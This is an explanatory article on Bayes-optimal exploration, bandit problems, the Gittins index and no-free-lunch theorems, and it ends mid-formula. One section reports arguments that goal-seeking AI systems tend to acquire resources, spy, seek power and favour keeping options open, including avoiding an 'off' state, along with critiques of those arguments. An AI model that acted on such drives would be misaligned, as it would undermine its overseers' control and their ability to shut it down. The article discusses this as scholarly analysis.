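# Bayes-optimal exploration, its dependence on a prior over tasks, and whether exploration can be independent of reward

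## Exploration, reward and priors over tasks

Exploration is behaviour that serves to find something out. In decision theory and machine learning, its opposite is exploitation, which means making the best of what one already knows. A person in a new city explores by trying an unfamiliar restaurant and exploits by returning to one they liked. A foraging animal, a doctor with two treatments of uncertain merit and a computer program learning a game all face the same choice. Decision theory specifies exactly how much exploration is worthwhile, but only for an agent that starts with a probability distribution over the situations it might be in. It is much less clear whether an agent could explore well without such a distribution, or at least without regard to what it is trying to achieve.

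### A corridor of closed doors

An agent stands in a corridor of closed doors, some of which hide coins. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, here the agent's position and which doors are open. The *actions* are to step left, step right and open the nearest door. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the possible results of each action and their probabilities. A step left moves the agent one place, and a stiff door opens on eight tries out of ten. The *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action, here the number of coins gained, and the agent's score is the sum of these numbers. The dynamics and reward function together make up a *task*. The standard mathematical model of a task is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

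A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as "walk to the far end and open the last door". An *episode* is one run through the task from a starting state, and the *horizon* is the number of steps in it. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards when early reward is better than late reward or the run has no fixed end. The score is then r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … At γ = 0.9, a coin collected ten steps from now counts about a third as much as a coin collected now.

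Exploration matters because an agent usually doesn't know its task. If it did, it could calculate what to do without exploring. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) uses the example of a robot cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, where it doesn't know which cabinets hold the pots or which shelf holds the spices. The robot may still know a good deal about kitchens in general. This knowledge is a *prior over tasks*, a probability distribution over the tasks the agent may face, which it has before it observes anything. Each time the robot opens a cabinet, it updates the distribution by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each candidate kitchen by the probability of seeing what it saw if it were in that kitchen, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The updated distribution is the *posterior*, and the distribution the agent has at any given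 moment is its *belief state*.

### Exploring against exploiting

In a smaller version of the corridor, there are only two doors, and the agent gets ten openings in total. The coins are replaced after each opening. The agent knows that the left door always yields 6 coins. The right door yields either 10 coins every time or nothing every time, and the agent's prior assigns each possibility a probability of one half. The right door is therefore worth 5 coins per opening on average, so an agent that cared only about the next opening would choose the left door.

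Over ten openings, however, the agent does better on average by trying the right door first. Half the time it finds 10 coins, stays there and ends with 100. Otherwise it finds nothing, goes back to the left door and ends with 54. The average is 77, compared with a certain 60 if it never tries the right door. Statisticians call a repeated choice like this a *bandit* problem, after the slot machine, and each option an arm. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same conflict in larger problems, where an agent that sees little of its surroundings decides badly, while one that concentrates on the unseen parts gives up immediate reward.

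How the conflict is resolved depends on the horizon and the prior. With one opening left, trying the right door yields 5 on average, compared with 6 for leaving it shut. With two left, the totals are 13 and 12. For n openings, trying the door is worthwhile when the probability that it is good exceeds 3/(2n + 3), which is 0.6 for one opening and about 0.13 for ten. (An endless series of openings with a discount factor of 0.9 gives the same 0.13.) So with ten openings left in the same corridor, an agent should try the door if its prior probability that the door is good is one in five, but not if it is one in ten.

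*Regret* is the reward an agent loses compared with acting optimally from the start. If the right door holds 10 coins, never trying it gives a regret of 40. If it holds nothing, trying it once gives a regret of 6. At even odds, the expected regret is 3 for the agent that tries the door and 20 for the agent that does not. The *Bayes-optimal* policy is the one with the highest expected total reward under a given prior. One can compute it in principle by adding the belief state to the state, which makes learning part of planning. An agent with no probabilities could still compare the largest regret of each option, 6 for trying the door and 40 for never trying it, and choose the smaller. This is the *worst-case* or minimax criterion, and it still requires a list of the tasks that count as possible.

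How an agent should explore also depends on which episodes count towards the score. Beck and colleagues distinguish applications in which every episode counts from those that allow a free period at the start, and observe that a free period makes riskier exploration worthwhile. In the corridor, if the first opening is a free trial, the agent should use it on the right door at any probability above zero.

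### What information is worth

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper on the likely motives of advanced artificial agents, defines the value of information in the usual way, as the expected value of the best decisions made with the information minus that of the best decisions made without it. Suppose the right door has a keyhole and the agent has one opening left. If the agent looks first, half the time it sees 10 coins and takes them, and half the time it settles for 6. Looking raises the average from 6 coins to 8, so it is worth 2 coins.

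If only the coins change, so that the right door holds either 5 or 3, again at even odds, looking resolves as much uncertainty as before but is worth nothing, because the left door's 6 is better than either. Information is valuable only if it might change a later choice, and the reward function determines which choices it might change. This is the main difficulty for any drive to explore that ignores reward.

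In the simple model, the value of information is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. But gathering information usually takes resources, and Bostrom lists several reasons why an agent might want to know less: knowledge takes time to acquire and room to store, and good advisers can make it unnecessary. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

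A stranger kind of exception appears in the philosopher Gallow's draft paper *Instrumental Divergence*, which describes an agent that gives up paperclips to stay ignorant, although paperclips are all it values. The agent will soon have the chance to hand over one paperclip. Yesterday a forecaster with perfect foresight studied its program and credited it with 100 paperclips if the forecast was that it would hand one over. The agent can now give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the forecast. If it hears the forecast, it will have no reason to hand over a paperclip, and the forecaster will have foreseen this and credited it with nothing. If it stays ignorant, and chooses the action it would be gladdest to learn it had chosen, it will hand over the paperclip and finish with 9, so it gives up the 90. An agent that could hold itself to a plan would not need to avoid the forecast. The simple model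 excludes such cases by assuming that nobody else can see into the agent.

### Three meanings of "general exploration"

A "general tendency to explore" can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

No single way of exploring is best for every task, so exploration cannot be independent of reward in that sense. Suppose an agent is in one of two corridors that it cannot tell apart beforehand. In one, the right door holds 10 coins, and the best first move is to open it. In the other, the right door holds nothing, and the best first move is to go left. Any rule the agent follows falls short of the best result in at least one corridor. The no-free-lunch theorems extend this point much further.

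A more modest idea is a *reward-independent exploration drive*, which lets behaviour vary but has every good agent place the same fixed value on information, whatever its reward function. Suppose an agent does not plan ahead, but compares the expected coins from the next opening and adds a fixed bonus for any door whose contents it does not know. If the right door holds 7 or 0 coins at even odds and ten openings remain, trying it is correct, since it yields 62 coins on average against 60 from the known door, which gives 6 per opening. The agent will try it only if the bonus is above 2.5. If the right door holds 5 or 3 instead, trying it is a mistake, which the agent avoids only if the bonus is below 2. No single bonus gets both cases right, and setting the bonus by a formula based on the odds alone would not help, because the odds are the same. An agent that planned ahead with its prior would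 get both right with no bonus. A fixed bonus might still be a decent rule of thumb for agents that cannot plan so well, which is roughly how engineers use it.

The last possibility is that one way of exploring does well on average over a broad range of tasks. This is coherent, because for any given prior over tasks, a Bayes-optimal policy is by definition one that does best on average. But the average depends on how the tasks are weighted, so anyone who says that a policy explores well "in general" in this sense is assuming a distribution over tasks, explicitly or not. Such a policy also still depends on reward, because the agent explores for the sake of reward even though it doesn't yet know which reward it will be. Meta-reinforcement learning tries to learn such a policy by training one agent on many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one.

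Amin and colleagues classify exploration methods by whether reward affects the choice of exploratory actions. Their reward-free class contains methods that act at random and methods that follow an internal signal in place of the task's reward. Their reward-based class includes what they call deliberate exploration, which tries to balance exploration and exploitation optimally and usually starts from a prior. This classification of algorithms is easy to confuse with the claims above. Reward-free methods exist and sometimes work, but that does not imply that a good agent would have the same curiosity under every reward function.

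### Same corridor, different coins

Tasks can differ in their reward functions, their dynamics, or both. Beck and colleagues note that in practice the tasks in a training set commonly share states and actions but differ in rewards, dynamics and starting points. Whether exploration can be independent of reward depends heavily on which of these vary.

Suppose the doors, distances and stiff hinges stay the same, and each new task changes only where the coins are. A map of the corridor is then useful for every later task, so an agent could sensibly explore before it had seen any reward. This is the strongest case for reward-independent exploration. Even here, the agent has to decide how accurate a map to make, and it should spend little time on a cupboard that no plausible reward function would make relevant.

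If the dynamics vary too, a map of one corridor helps in the next only to the extent that the prior relates the two. Exploring may also be harmless in some corridors and dangerous in others. For example, an agent that tries every door could get trapped in a corridor where doors lock behind it.

Gallow asks what a rational agent would probably do if we knew nothing about its desires, and finds a natural probability distribution over desires. Under this distribution, we expect every possible world to satisfy the agent equally well, deviations above and below that level are equally likely, and satisfaction in one world is independent of satisfaction in another. Gallow knows of no natural distribution over all decision problems. Claims about "most reward functions" in a fixed environment therefore have a firmer basis than claims about "most tasks", though they still depend on a choice of distribution.

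### Information as a means to most ends

Interest in a general drive to explore comes partly from the argument that most goals give a system reason to explore. In *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro listed "drives" that nearly any goal-seeking system would have, including a drive to acquire resources. He added an exploration drive in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). His example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It would benefit from getting computing power, and money for books and tutors, as soon as possible, so it has reason to search for resources and to gather information by trading, spying or building better sensors. This drive is narrower than curiosity about everything, because the robot explores in order to acquire resources.

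Bostrom stated the general idea as the instrumental convergence thesis: some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He therefore expects agents to value many kinds of information, but adds that the useful kinds depend on the agent's goals and situation, and that there is no general reason to seek useless knowledge. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the inference that agents are likely to pursue an aim because it would help them achieve their goals. Money would help with most people's goals, yet most people would not rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other things. Likewise, information can be useful for most goals without most agents giving up much to get it.

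"Most" also needs a definition. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines it for a related claim, that optimal behaviour tends to keep options open. The paper holds the dynamics fixed and varies the reward function. Suppose the corridor forks, with one room on the left and two on the right, and the agent must choose a side and then stay in one room for good. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three rooms in six ways, and in four of them the best room is on the right. The theorems generalise this count. For any reward function, at least as many of its reshufflings favour the side with more options as favour the other.

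Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on how reward functions are weighted. They define power as, roughly, the average over reward functions of the best score available from a place. If each room's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, power is 1/2 on the left side and 2/3 on the right. If the distribution puts all its weight on rewarding the left room, the left side has more power. They also note that counting every reshuffling once is a choice, since designers may be more likely to specify some reward functions than others. The agents in these theorems act optimally in an environment they can fully observe, so they have nothing to find out. The results concern keeping options open and do not show that most goals favour exploring.

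Thorstad doubts that such counts reveal much about behaviour, since an agent pursues its own values and not reshufflings of them. The counts also depend on how one divides up the world. If one divides the single room on the left into three alcoves, each with its own reward, the best of the five places is on the left three times in five. Thorstad makes this point by replacing an agent's "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which the theorems then favour entering. One can reply that a sensible agent would value all those states about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it relies on a prior about what agents care about rather than on counting. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a more general version of the convergence thesis, but concedes that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options, so the thesis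 does not help to predict what the agent will do.

Gallow finds less support than Omohundro or Bostrom for the idea that agents with widely varying goals would seek information. When desires are drawn at random as described above, any two acts are equally likely to be the better one. With more options or several stages of choice, some biases appear towards acts that leave less to chance, keep the agent's present desires, or allow more choices later. Gallow finds no bias towards improving one's own cognition, which if anything seems to leave more to chance, because the agent cannot foresee what its improved self will choose. A free look through the keyhole could never hurt the agent in the corridor because that agent cares only about coins. Gallow's random desires extend to everything, including whether the agent looked, so the agent is as likely to dislike looking as to like it.

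## Exact solutions: Bayes-adaptive planning and the Gittins index

Given a prior over tasks and a reward function, one can in principle calculate how much an agent should explore. The calculation is easy to write down but usually impossible to carry out. By the 1940s, statisticians had encountered the simplest version, choosing repeatedly between two uncertain options. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) repeats Peter Whittle's story that the problem distracted Allied analysts so badly during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany.

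The general solution is to add the agent's beliefs to its state and then plan as usual. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to Richard Bellman (1956), Martin (1967) and Michael Duff's doctoral thesis (2002).

### Planning over beliefs

Suppose the agent faces one of several candidate tasks, which share their states and actions. Its prior b₀ gives each candidate m a probability b₀(m). When it takes action a in state s, it sees a next state s′ and a reward r, and Bayes' rule turns its belief b into a new belief b′:

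b′(m) = b(m) · P(s′, r | s, a, m) / P(s′, r | s, a, b)

The denominator is the probability that the agent gave to this observation beforehand, averaged over the candidates:

P(s′, r | s, a, b) = Σₘ b(m) · P(s′, r | s, a, m)

So the agent can calculate the probability of every possible observation without knowing which task it is in, and each observation leads to exactly one new belief. The pair (s, b) therefore changes according to known probabilities that depend only on the current pair and the action. This makes the pair the state of a Markov decision process, called the *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*. The agent knows the rules of this process completely, because its uncertainty about the task is now part of the state.

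The standard method for a known process now applies. Let Vₙ(s, b) be the highest expected total reward with n steps left, and let V₀ = 0. Then

Vₙ(s, b) = maxₐ Σ P(s′, r | s, a, b) · [ r + γ Vₙ₋₁(s′, b′) ]

where the sum runs over all possible next states and rewards. This is the Bellman equation, and one solves it backwards from the last step. The Bayes-optimal policy takes, at every state and belief, an action that attains the maximum.

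The prior enters the equation only as the agent's starting belief, but every later belief is updated from it, so it affects every probability. The square brackets contain only immediate and future reward. The equation has no novelty bonus, uncertainty term, or curiosity parameter. Information matters only because it changes the belief from b to b′, and an agent with a more accurate belief can usually collect more reward.

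In the two-door corridor, let p be the probability that the right door holds 10 coins. With one opening left, V₁(p) is the larger of 6 and 10p. If p = 1/2 and two openings are left, trying the right door first yields 5 coins on average, one fewer than the left door's 6, but it raises the average value of the last opening from 6 to 8. This two-coin gain equals the value of looking through the keyhole, and the equation includes it without a separate term for information.

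The equation also shows why information cannot hurt in this model. Plotted against p, V₁ is flat at 6 until p reaches 0.6 and then climbs, so the graph bends upwards. Bayes' rule leaves the belief unchanged on average. A belief of 0.5, for example, moves to 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the graph bends upwards between these two points, its average height at them is greater than its height midway between them, and the difference is the value of the information. If the graph is straight between them, the information is worth nothing. The bend is where the best door changes, so its position depends on the coins.

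Zintgraf and colleagues write that a Bayes-optimal agent reduces its uncertainty only as far as this helps it get more reward within the horizon. They add that the horizon can cover several episodes, and the agent will then accept a low reward in the first episode to get more in later ones. On average, a Bayes-optimal agent can never do better than an agent that knows the task from the start.

### Searching a grid

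Zintgraf and colleagues compare two ways of exploring a 5×5 grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and must find a hidden goal cell, which is equally likely to be any cell not close to the start. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step on the goal and −0.1 for each step elsewhere. After 15 steps, it returns to the corner for another episode, with the goal in the same place.

The belief state here assigns equal probability to every candidate cell the agent has not yet visited and zero to the rest. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the remaining candidates along an efficient route until it finds the goal.

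The alternative is *posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling after William Thompson, who proposed it in 1933. The agent draws one candidate task according to its current belief and acts as though that task were the real one. After a while it updates its belief and draws again. In the grid, it picks a possible goal cell, takes the shortest route there, finds nothing, and picks another, which may lie back the way it came. Averaged over all goal positions, the Bayes-optimal agent performs as well from the second episode onwards as an agent that knows the goal, while posterior sampling takes six episodes to reach that level.

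Posterior sampling is popular because it only requires planning for one known task at a time, but it doesn't account for how much time remains to use what the agent learns. In the corridor, at even odds, an agent using posterior sampling tries the right door with probability one half at each opening until it has tried it once. Over ten openings it collects 75 coins on average, which is close to the Bayes-optimal 77 and far above the 60 for never exploring. But with a single opening left, it still tries the right door half the time and averages 5.5 coins, when leaving that door alone would give 6.

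Posterior sampling also never takes an action only to gain information. If a look through the keyhole costs one coin and one opening remains, the Bayes-optimal agent looks and nets 7 coins on average. An agent using posterior sampling does not look, because it plans as though it already knew what is behind the door.

### Scoring one arm at a time

In a bandit problem, only the agent's beliefs about the arms change. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, describe the standard case, in which each arm is a medical treatment with an unknown success rate. A success gives a reward of 1 and a failure gives 0. The prior for each rate is usually a Beta distribution. Beta(1,1) makes every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. Each success adds one to the first number, and each failure adds one to the second. The mean is the first number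 divided by the sum of the two. After one success and two failures, Beta(1,1) becomes Beta(2,3), with a mean of 0.4.

With several arms, the Bellman equation has to be solved for all of them jointly, because the value of trying one arm depends on which others the agent can switch to if that one does poorly. In 1974 John Gittins and D. M. Jones showed that, under certain conditions, the agent can act optimally by scoring each arm separately and pulling the one with the highest score. *The Gittins Index*, a tutorial by Scully and Terenin (2025), retells another of Whittle's stories, in which an eminent colleague was asked what he would say if told that someone had solved the multi-armed bandit problem. He replied that it was "not of such a nature that it *can* be solved".

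The score is the *Gittins index*. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, gives the definition as

G = max over τ of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1) ] / E[ 1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1) ]

The numerator is the expected discounted reward from pulling the arm until time τ, and the denominator is the expected discounted time spent pulling it. The time τ is a *stopping time*, a rule for when to quit that uses only what the agent has seen so far, and it must allow at least one pull. Weber's example of a rule that is not a stopping time is to stop toasting bread seven seconds before it starts to smoke.

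For example, take an arm that either pays 1 every time or never pays, with equal probability, and let γ = 0.9. If the agent pulls once and quits, the ratio is 0.5/1. If it never quits, the ratio is 5/10, which is also 0.5. If it quits only after a failure, the expected reward is still 5, because it quits only when the arm never pays, but the expected discounted time falls from 10 to 5.5. The ratio is then 5/5.5, or 0.909, and no rule does better. This is higher than the arm's average pay-off of 0.5 because the agent can quit. For a general discount factor, the index of this arm is 1/(2 − γ).

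An equivalent definition uses a second arm that pays a known amount λ on every pull. The Gittins index is the value of λ at which the agent is indifferent between pulling the known arm forever and starting with the uncertain arm, with the option of switching later. Scully and Terenin treat this comparison with an equivalent sure option as the main idea behind the theory.

### Three arms with the same average

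The following three arms each have an expected reward of 0.5 per pull, but an agent should treat them very differently. The agent has tested the first thoroughly and holds the belief Beta(50,50), which it would reach from Beta(1,1) after 49 successes and 49 failures. The second is untested, with the belief Beta(1,1). The third is the all-or-nothing arm.

Suppose the agent has only two pulls, without discounting, and the alternative is a sure arm paying λ. If the agent starts on the uncertain arm, it expects 0.5 from the first pull. Half the time that pull succeeds, and the agent stays with the arm, whose mean is now m. Otherwise it switches to the sure arm and gets λ. Its expected total is 0.5 + 0.5m + 0.5λ, compared with 2λ for the sure arm, so the agent is indifferent when λ = (1 + m)/3. One success raises the mean of the well-tested arm only to 51/101, or 0.505. It raises the mean of the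 untested arm to 2/3, and that of the all-or-nothing arm to 1. The indifference pay-offs are therefore about 0.502, 0.556 and 0.667.

If the sure arm now pays 0.6, pulling it twice gives 1.2. Starting on the all-or-nothing arm gives 1.3 on average, compared with 1.13 for the untested arm and 1.1 for the well-tested arm. Only the all-or-nothing arm is worth exploring, and this is due to its prior, since the mean reward, the reward function and the number of pulls are the same in each case.

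Comparing with a sure arm is legitimate for short runs as well as endless ones. *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011) shows that such a break-even pay-off exists for a wide class of ways of weighting early pulls against late ones, and that the Gittins index is the case of endless pulls with a constant discount factor. For that case, Katehakis and Derman (1985), in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials*, published tables from which one can read off the values for the well-tested and untested arms. (Their entries are totals over an endless run, so one multiplies by 1 − γ to get a pay-off per pull.)

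| Belief about the arm | Two pulls in all | Endless pulls, γ = 0.75 | Endless pulls, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well tested, Beta(50,50) | 0.502 | 0.504 | 0.508 |
| Untested, Beta(1,1) | 0.556 | 0.621 | 0.703 |
| All or nothing | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.909 |

A more patient agent gives every arm a higher index, and the increase depends on how much there is to learn about the arm. In Villar and colleagues' table, the index at γ = 0.99 is 0.870 for the untested arm and 0.990 for the all-or-nothing arm. According to *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019), the index approaches a quantile of the prior for very patient agents. Such agents therefore rank arms mainly by how good they might plausibly be, and much less by their averages.

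Gittins and Wang (1992), in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*, split the index into the expected immediate reward and a remainder, which they call the learning component. At γ = 0.9, the learning component is 0.008 for the well-tested arm, 0.203 for the untested arm and 0.409 for the all-or-nothing arm. It can rank an arm above one with a higher average pay-off. In Weber's table for γ = 0.9, an arm at Beta(2,3) has an index of 0.5163 and an arm at Beta(6,7) has 0.5156, so the agent should pull the Beta(2,3) arm, although its mean is 0.40 and the other arm's is 0.46.

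The learning component looks like an exploration bonus, but it depends on the reward function. Suppose that a success now pays 0.6 and a failure 0.4. The agent sees the same successes and failures and learns as much from them, and the untested arm still pays 0.5 on average. But its learning component falls to a fifth of what it was, from 0.203 to 0.041. If success and failure both pay 0.5, it falls to zero. The correct bonus depends jointly on the reward function, the prior and the discount factor.

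### Why the highest index wins

An agent maximises its expected total discounted reward by always pulling the arm whose current index is highest. Many people have proved this theorem since Gittins. *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (Weber, 1992) gives a proof that needs almost no algebra.

A gambler in a casino with a single arm pays a fixed charge for each pull and can quit at any time. By the definition above, the arm's Gittins index is the highest charge at which it is worth starting. If the arm performs badly, its index drops below the charge and the gambler wants to leave. The casino then lowers the charge to the new index, which makes it just worth staying. It never raises the charge again, even if the arm recovers. Weber calls this charge the *prevailing charge*, and it equals the lowest index the arm has had so far.

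Now suppose the gambler can choose among many such arms, paying the prevailing charge of whichever arm he pulls. No strategy can make a profit on average, because each arm on its own can at best break even. So under any strategy, the expected reward is at most the expected total charge.

The next step is to find the strategy that maximizes the total discounted charge. Each arm's charges form a sequence that never rises and depends only on that arm's own results. Because of discounting, the total is greatest when the largest charges come first. If one arm's charges run 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3 and another's run 20, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2, the best order is 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2. Always pulling the arm with the highest prevailing charge, as the index rule does, produces this order.

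Finally, a gambler who follows the index rule breaks even on average. A gambler loses money on average only by leaving an arm while its index is above the prevailing charge, when the next stretch of play would be profitable, and the index rule never does this. On average, no strategy earns more than it pays in charges, and none pays more than the index rule, which earns as much as it pays, so no strategy can beat the index rule.

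The same reasoning applies to problems that do not look like slot machines. In the Pandora's box problem, an agent pays to open boxes and keeps only one prize. Scully and Terenin give an example in which the agent already has a prize of 10 and can open two more boxes at a cost of 1 each. One holds 14 with probability one half, the other holds 18 with probability one fifth, and each is otherwise empty. If the agent could open only one more box, it should choose the one that may hold 14, which gives an average of 11 after costs, compared with 10.6 for the other. Since it can open both, it should start with the one that may hold 18, which gives an average of 11.4, compared with 11.3 for the reverse order.

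A box's index is the smallest prize in hand that would make the box not worth opening. The index is 12 for the box that may hold 14 and 13 for the box that may hold 18, so it gives the right order. The box that may hold 14 is more uncertain because its odds are even, so an agent that always resolved the greatest uncertainty first would start with the wrong box.

### Where the theorem stops

Scully and Terenin report that the bandit researcher Tor Lattimore calls the setting of Gittins's theorem the "miraculous case". The theorem's conditions are narrow. Villar and colleagues list four: the agent pulls at most one arm at a time, arms it does not pull do not change, the horizon is infinite and the discount factor is constant. The arms must also be independent, so that pulling one reveals nothing about another. The proof uses each of these conditions, and simple examples show what goes wrong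 without them.

Independence between options matters most for exploration. Suppose exactly one of a hundred doors yields a reward of 1 every time, the others yield nothing, and a notice on the wall shows the number of the right door. Reading the notice takes one step and yields no reward. At γ = 0.9, an agent that reads it first collects 9 in discounted reward, while an agent that tries the doors in turn collects about 1 on average. But the notice has an index of zero when scored on its own, because it never yields a reward, and every untried door has an index above zero. An agent that followed the index rule would therefore never read the notice. Most real exploration is of this kind. People read maps and ask for directions, for example, to do better somewhere else.

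The rule can also be suboptimal when the agent pulls two arms at once, even if it knows all the rewards. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 5 on each of its first three pulls, two others give 6 on the first pull only, and all three give nothing afterwards. An agent that starts with the two highest indices collects both sixes at once and then has to collect the fives one at a time, for a discounted total of 24.2 at γ = 0.9. Pairing each six with a five would give it 24.95.

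With a fixed number of pulls, each pull reduces the time left for every arm, including those the agent didn't pull, so no arm stays as it was. Suppose the agent has two pulls and can choose between the all-or-nothing arm, whose indifference pay-off is 0.667, and an arm that pays 1 every time with probability one tenth and otherwise 0.6 every time. The second arm has the higher indifference pay-off, 0.673, but starting with it gives an average total of 1.28, compared with 1.32 for starting with the all-or-nothing arm. This happens because the indifference pay-off is calculated as if the agent could fall back on an option worth 0.673 per pull, and the agent has no such option.

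Villar and colleagues treat the problem with a fixed number of patients as a *restless* bandit, in which arms change even when they aren't pulled. Index rules for such problems are, in general, only approximations. Scully and Terenin argue that these approximations are often very good, and give examples from queueing and the search for the best setting of an expensive experiment.

### Settling on the worse arm

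An agent that explores optimally may never find out which arm is better. With γ = 0.9, an agent choosing between the untested arm and a sure arm paying 0.6 tries the untested arm first, because its index is 0.703. If that pull fails, the belief becomes Beta(1,2) and the index falls to 0.500, so the agent switches to the sure arm. It never switches back, because pulling the sure arm gives no information about the other one.

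If the true success rate is 0.9, this happens at least one time in ten. Leaving is still optimal under the agent's prior. After a single failure, the agent gives a probability of 0.16 to the arm's being better than 0.6, but the expected benefit of finding out is smaller than the reward it expects to lose by trying. For a more patient agent, with γ = 0.99, the arm's index is still 0.70 after one failure, according to Villar and colleagues' table. That agent leaves only if the second pull also fails, which lowers the index to 0.567.

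The economist Michael Rothschild proved the general point in 1974, in a model of a seller who learns about demand by trying different prices. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (Fudenberg and He, 2026) states the result that, at any fixed discount factor, an agent playing optimally may end up on the worse arm for good. Economists call this *incomplete learning*. It counts against any claim that a rational agent must want to know the truth about its environment. The Bayes-optimal agent maximizes expected reward, so it stops investigating when the expected gain is less than the reward it would give up.

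Some statisticians have preferred a different standard. Jacko distinguishes the school that follows Herbert Robbins, whose first priority is identifying the better arm in the long run, from the schools of Gittins and Donald Berry, which weigh learning against reward. Robbins's standard requires average regret to shrink to zero whatever the true success rates are, and Villar and colleagues point out that the agent must therefore keep sampling every arm forever.

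The two standards conflict in medicine. In Villar and colleagues' simulations, bandit designs gave more patients the better treatment than a conventional trial did, but they had much less statistical power, so they were less likely to show convincingly that the treatment was better. They propose a compromise that randomly assigns a fixed share of patients to the standard treatment and uses the bandit rule to allocate the rest among the experimental treatments.

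Fudenberg and He give a simple argument that incomplete learning loses less reward per step as the agent becomes more patient. Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99. An agent could pull every arm m times and then keep to the one with the best average. The trial period loses an amount of reward proportional to m. After that, errors in the averages lead to a likely loss proportional to 1/√m per step, or H/√m over the horizon. If m is about H^(2/3), both losses are proportional to H^(2/3), so the loss per step is proportional to H^(−1/3) and approaches zero as H grows. A Bayes-optimal agent does at least as well on average, because it could have followed the same plan.

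The average here is taken over the prior, so it could be low even if losses are large in tasks to which the prior gives little weight. Fudenberg and He prove that this does not happen if, roughly, the prior's density stays within constant multiples of a product of independent Dirichlet distributions, which extend the Beta family to more than two outcomes. The loss per step then goes to zero uniformly over all true pay-offs.

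A prior that rules nothing out can still keep the agent from finding the better arm, as another of their examples shows. Arms A and B can each pay 0, ½ or 1. The agent gives probability 9/10 to the hypothesis that A always pays ½ and B always pays 0, and spreads the remaining 1/10 evenly over all possible pay-off distributions. In reality, A always pays ½ and B always pays 1. The optimal policy under this prior is to pull A forever, however patient the agent is.

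The agent waits because it thinks it can test the pessimistic hypothesis without giving up reward. Under its prior, if that hypothesis is false, A will probably soon give a reward other than ½, and the agent can try B then. But A keeps giving ½, and each reward makes the agent more confident that B is worthless. The true reward distributions have prior probability zero in this example, but the agent also waits for most of its effective lifetime under distributions close to them, because A so rarely gives anything other than ½. The failure shows how a badly chosen prior can harm exploration, and it depends on the prior linking the two arms. If the arms were independent, pulling A would reveal nothing about B, and the agent would have no reason to wait.

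### Why exact planning is rarely possible

The Bellman equation has one value for every combination of state and belief, and the number of beliefs grows very quickly with the size of the problem. In the five-by-five grid, a belief is a list of the cells that might still hold the goal. With about twenty candidate cells, there are up to 2²⁰ such lists, or about a million, for each position of the agent. A ten-by-ten grid has up to about 10³⁰. This is a very easy case, because the agent knows how it moves, knows what the goal looks like and rules cells out with certainty.

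Villar and colleagues count the evaluations needed to plan medical treatments whose success rates have Beta(1,1) priors. Planning for K treatments over T patients takes C(T − 1, 2K) evaluations. For a hundred patients, that is about 3.8 million evaluations with two treatments, 1.1 billion with three, and 4 × 10²⁰ with ten. Computing the Gittins index takes about 4,851 however many treatments there are, because they all use the same table. The theorem matters in practice because of this saving, which is available only where the theorem's conditions hold or nearly hold.

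*Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017), a review of bandit theory, states that dynamic programming solves the Bayesian bandit problem exactly, but that computing the exact solution is infeasible in most cases. Jacko shows, however, that present-day computers can find the Bayes-optimal design for much larger two-armed trials than researchers commonly believe, although this helps little with many arms or with tasks in which the agent moves about.

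For such tasks, Zintgraf and colleagues name two obstacles besides planning. The designer usually does not know how to describe the possible dynamics and reward functions, so there is no prior to start from. Even with a prior, applying Bayes' rule exactly is often too hard. Posterior sampling removes only the need to plan over beliefs. Zintgraf and colleagues instead train a neural network on many tasks drawn from the prior, so that it learns to act roughly as the exact solution would.

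## Impossibility results: no free lunch and universal priors

Several theorems limit how well a designer who has no prior can do, either by choosing a way of exploring that doesn't need one or by using a single very broad prior for every task.

### Three boxes

Suppose there are three closed boxes in a row, each full or empty, and an agent is looking for full ones. There are eight ways to fill the boxes, and the agent gives each a probability of 1/8. It opens one box at a time, never the same one twice, and can choose the next box based on what it has found. For example, it might start in the middle, then go left if that box was full and right if it was empty.

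Under any rule, the agent's results form a string such as "full, empty, empty". Anyone who knows the rule and the string can work out the order in which the agent opened the boxes, and therefore which boxes were full. Two different fillings therefore never produce the same string, and since there are eight fillings and eight possible strings, each string occurs for exactly one filling. So under every rule, the agent finds its first full box at the first opening for four of the eight fillings, at the second for two, at the third for one, and never for the remaining one. Any other score that depends only on the string also has the same average over the eight fillings under every rule.

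Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved this for any finite number of options and possible values. Let f be the function that gives each option its value, and let d be the string of values that an algorithm a sees in its first m tries. Then the sum

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a)

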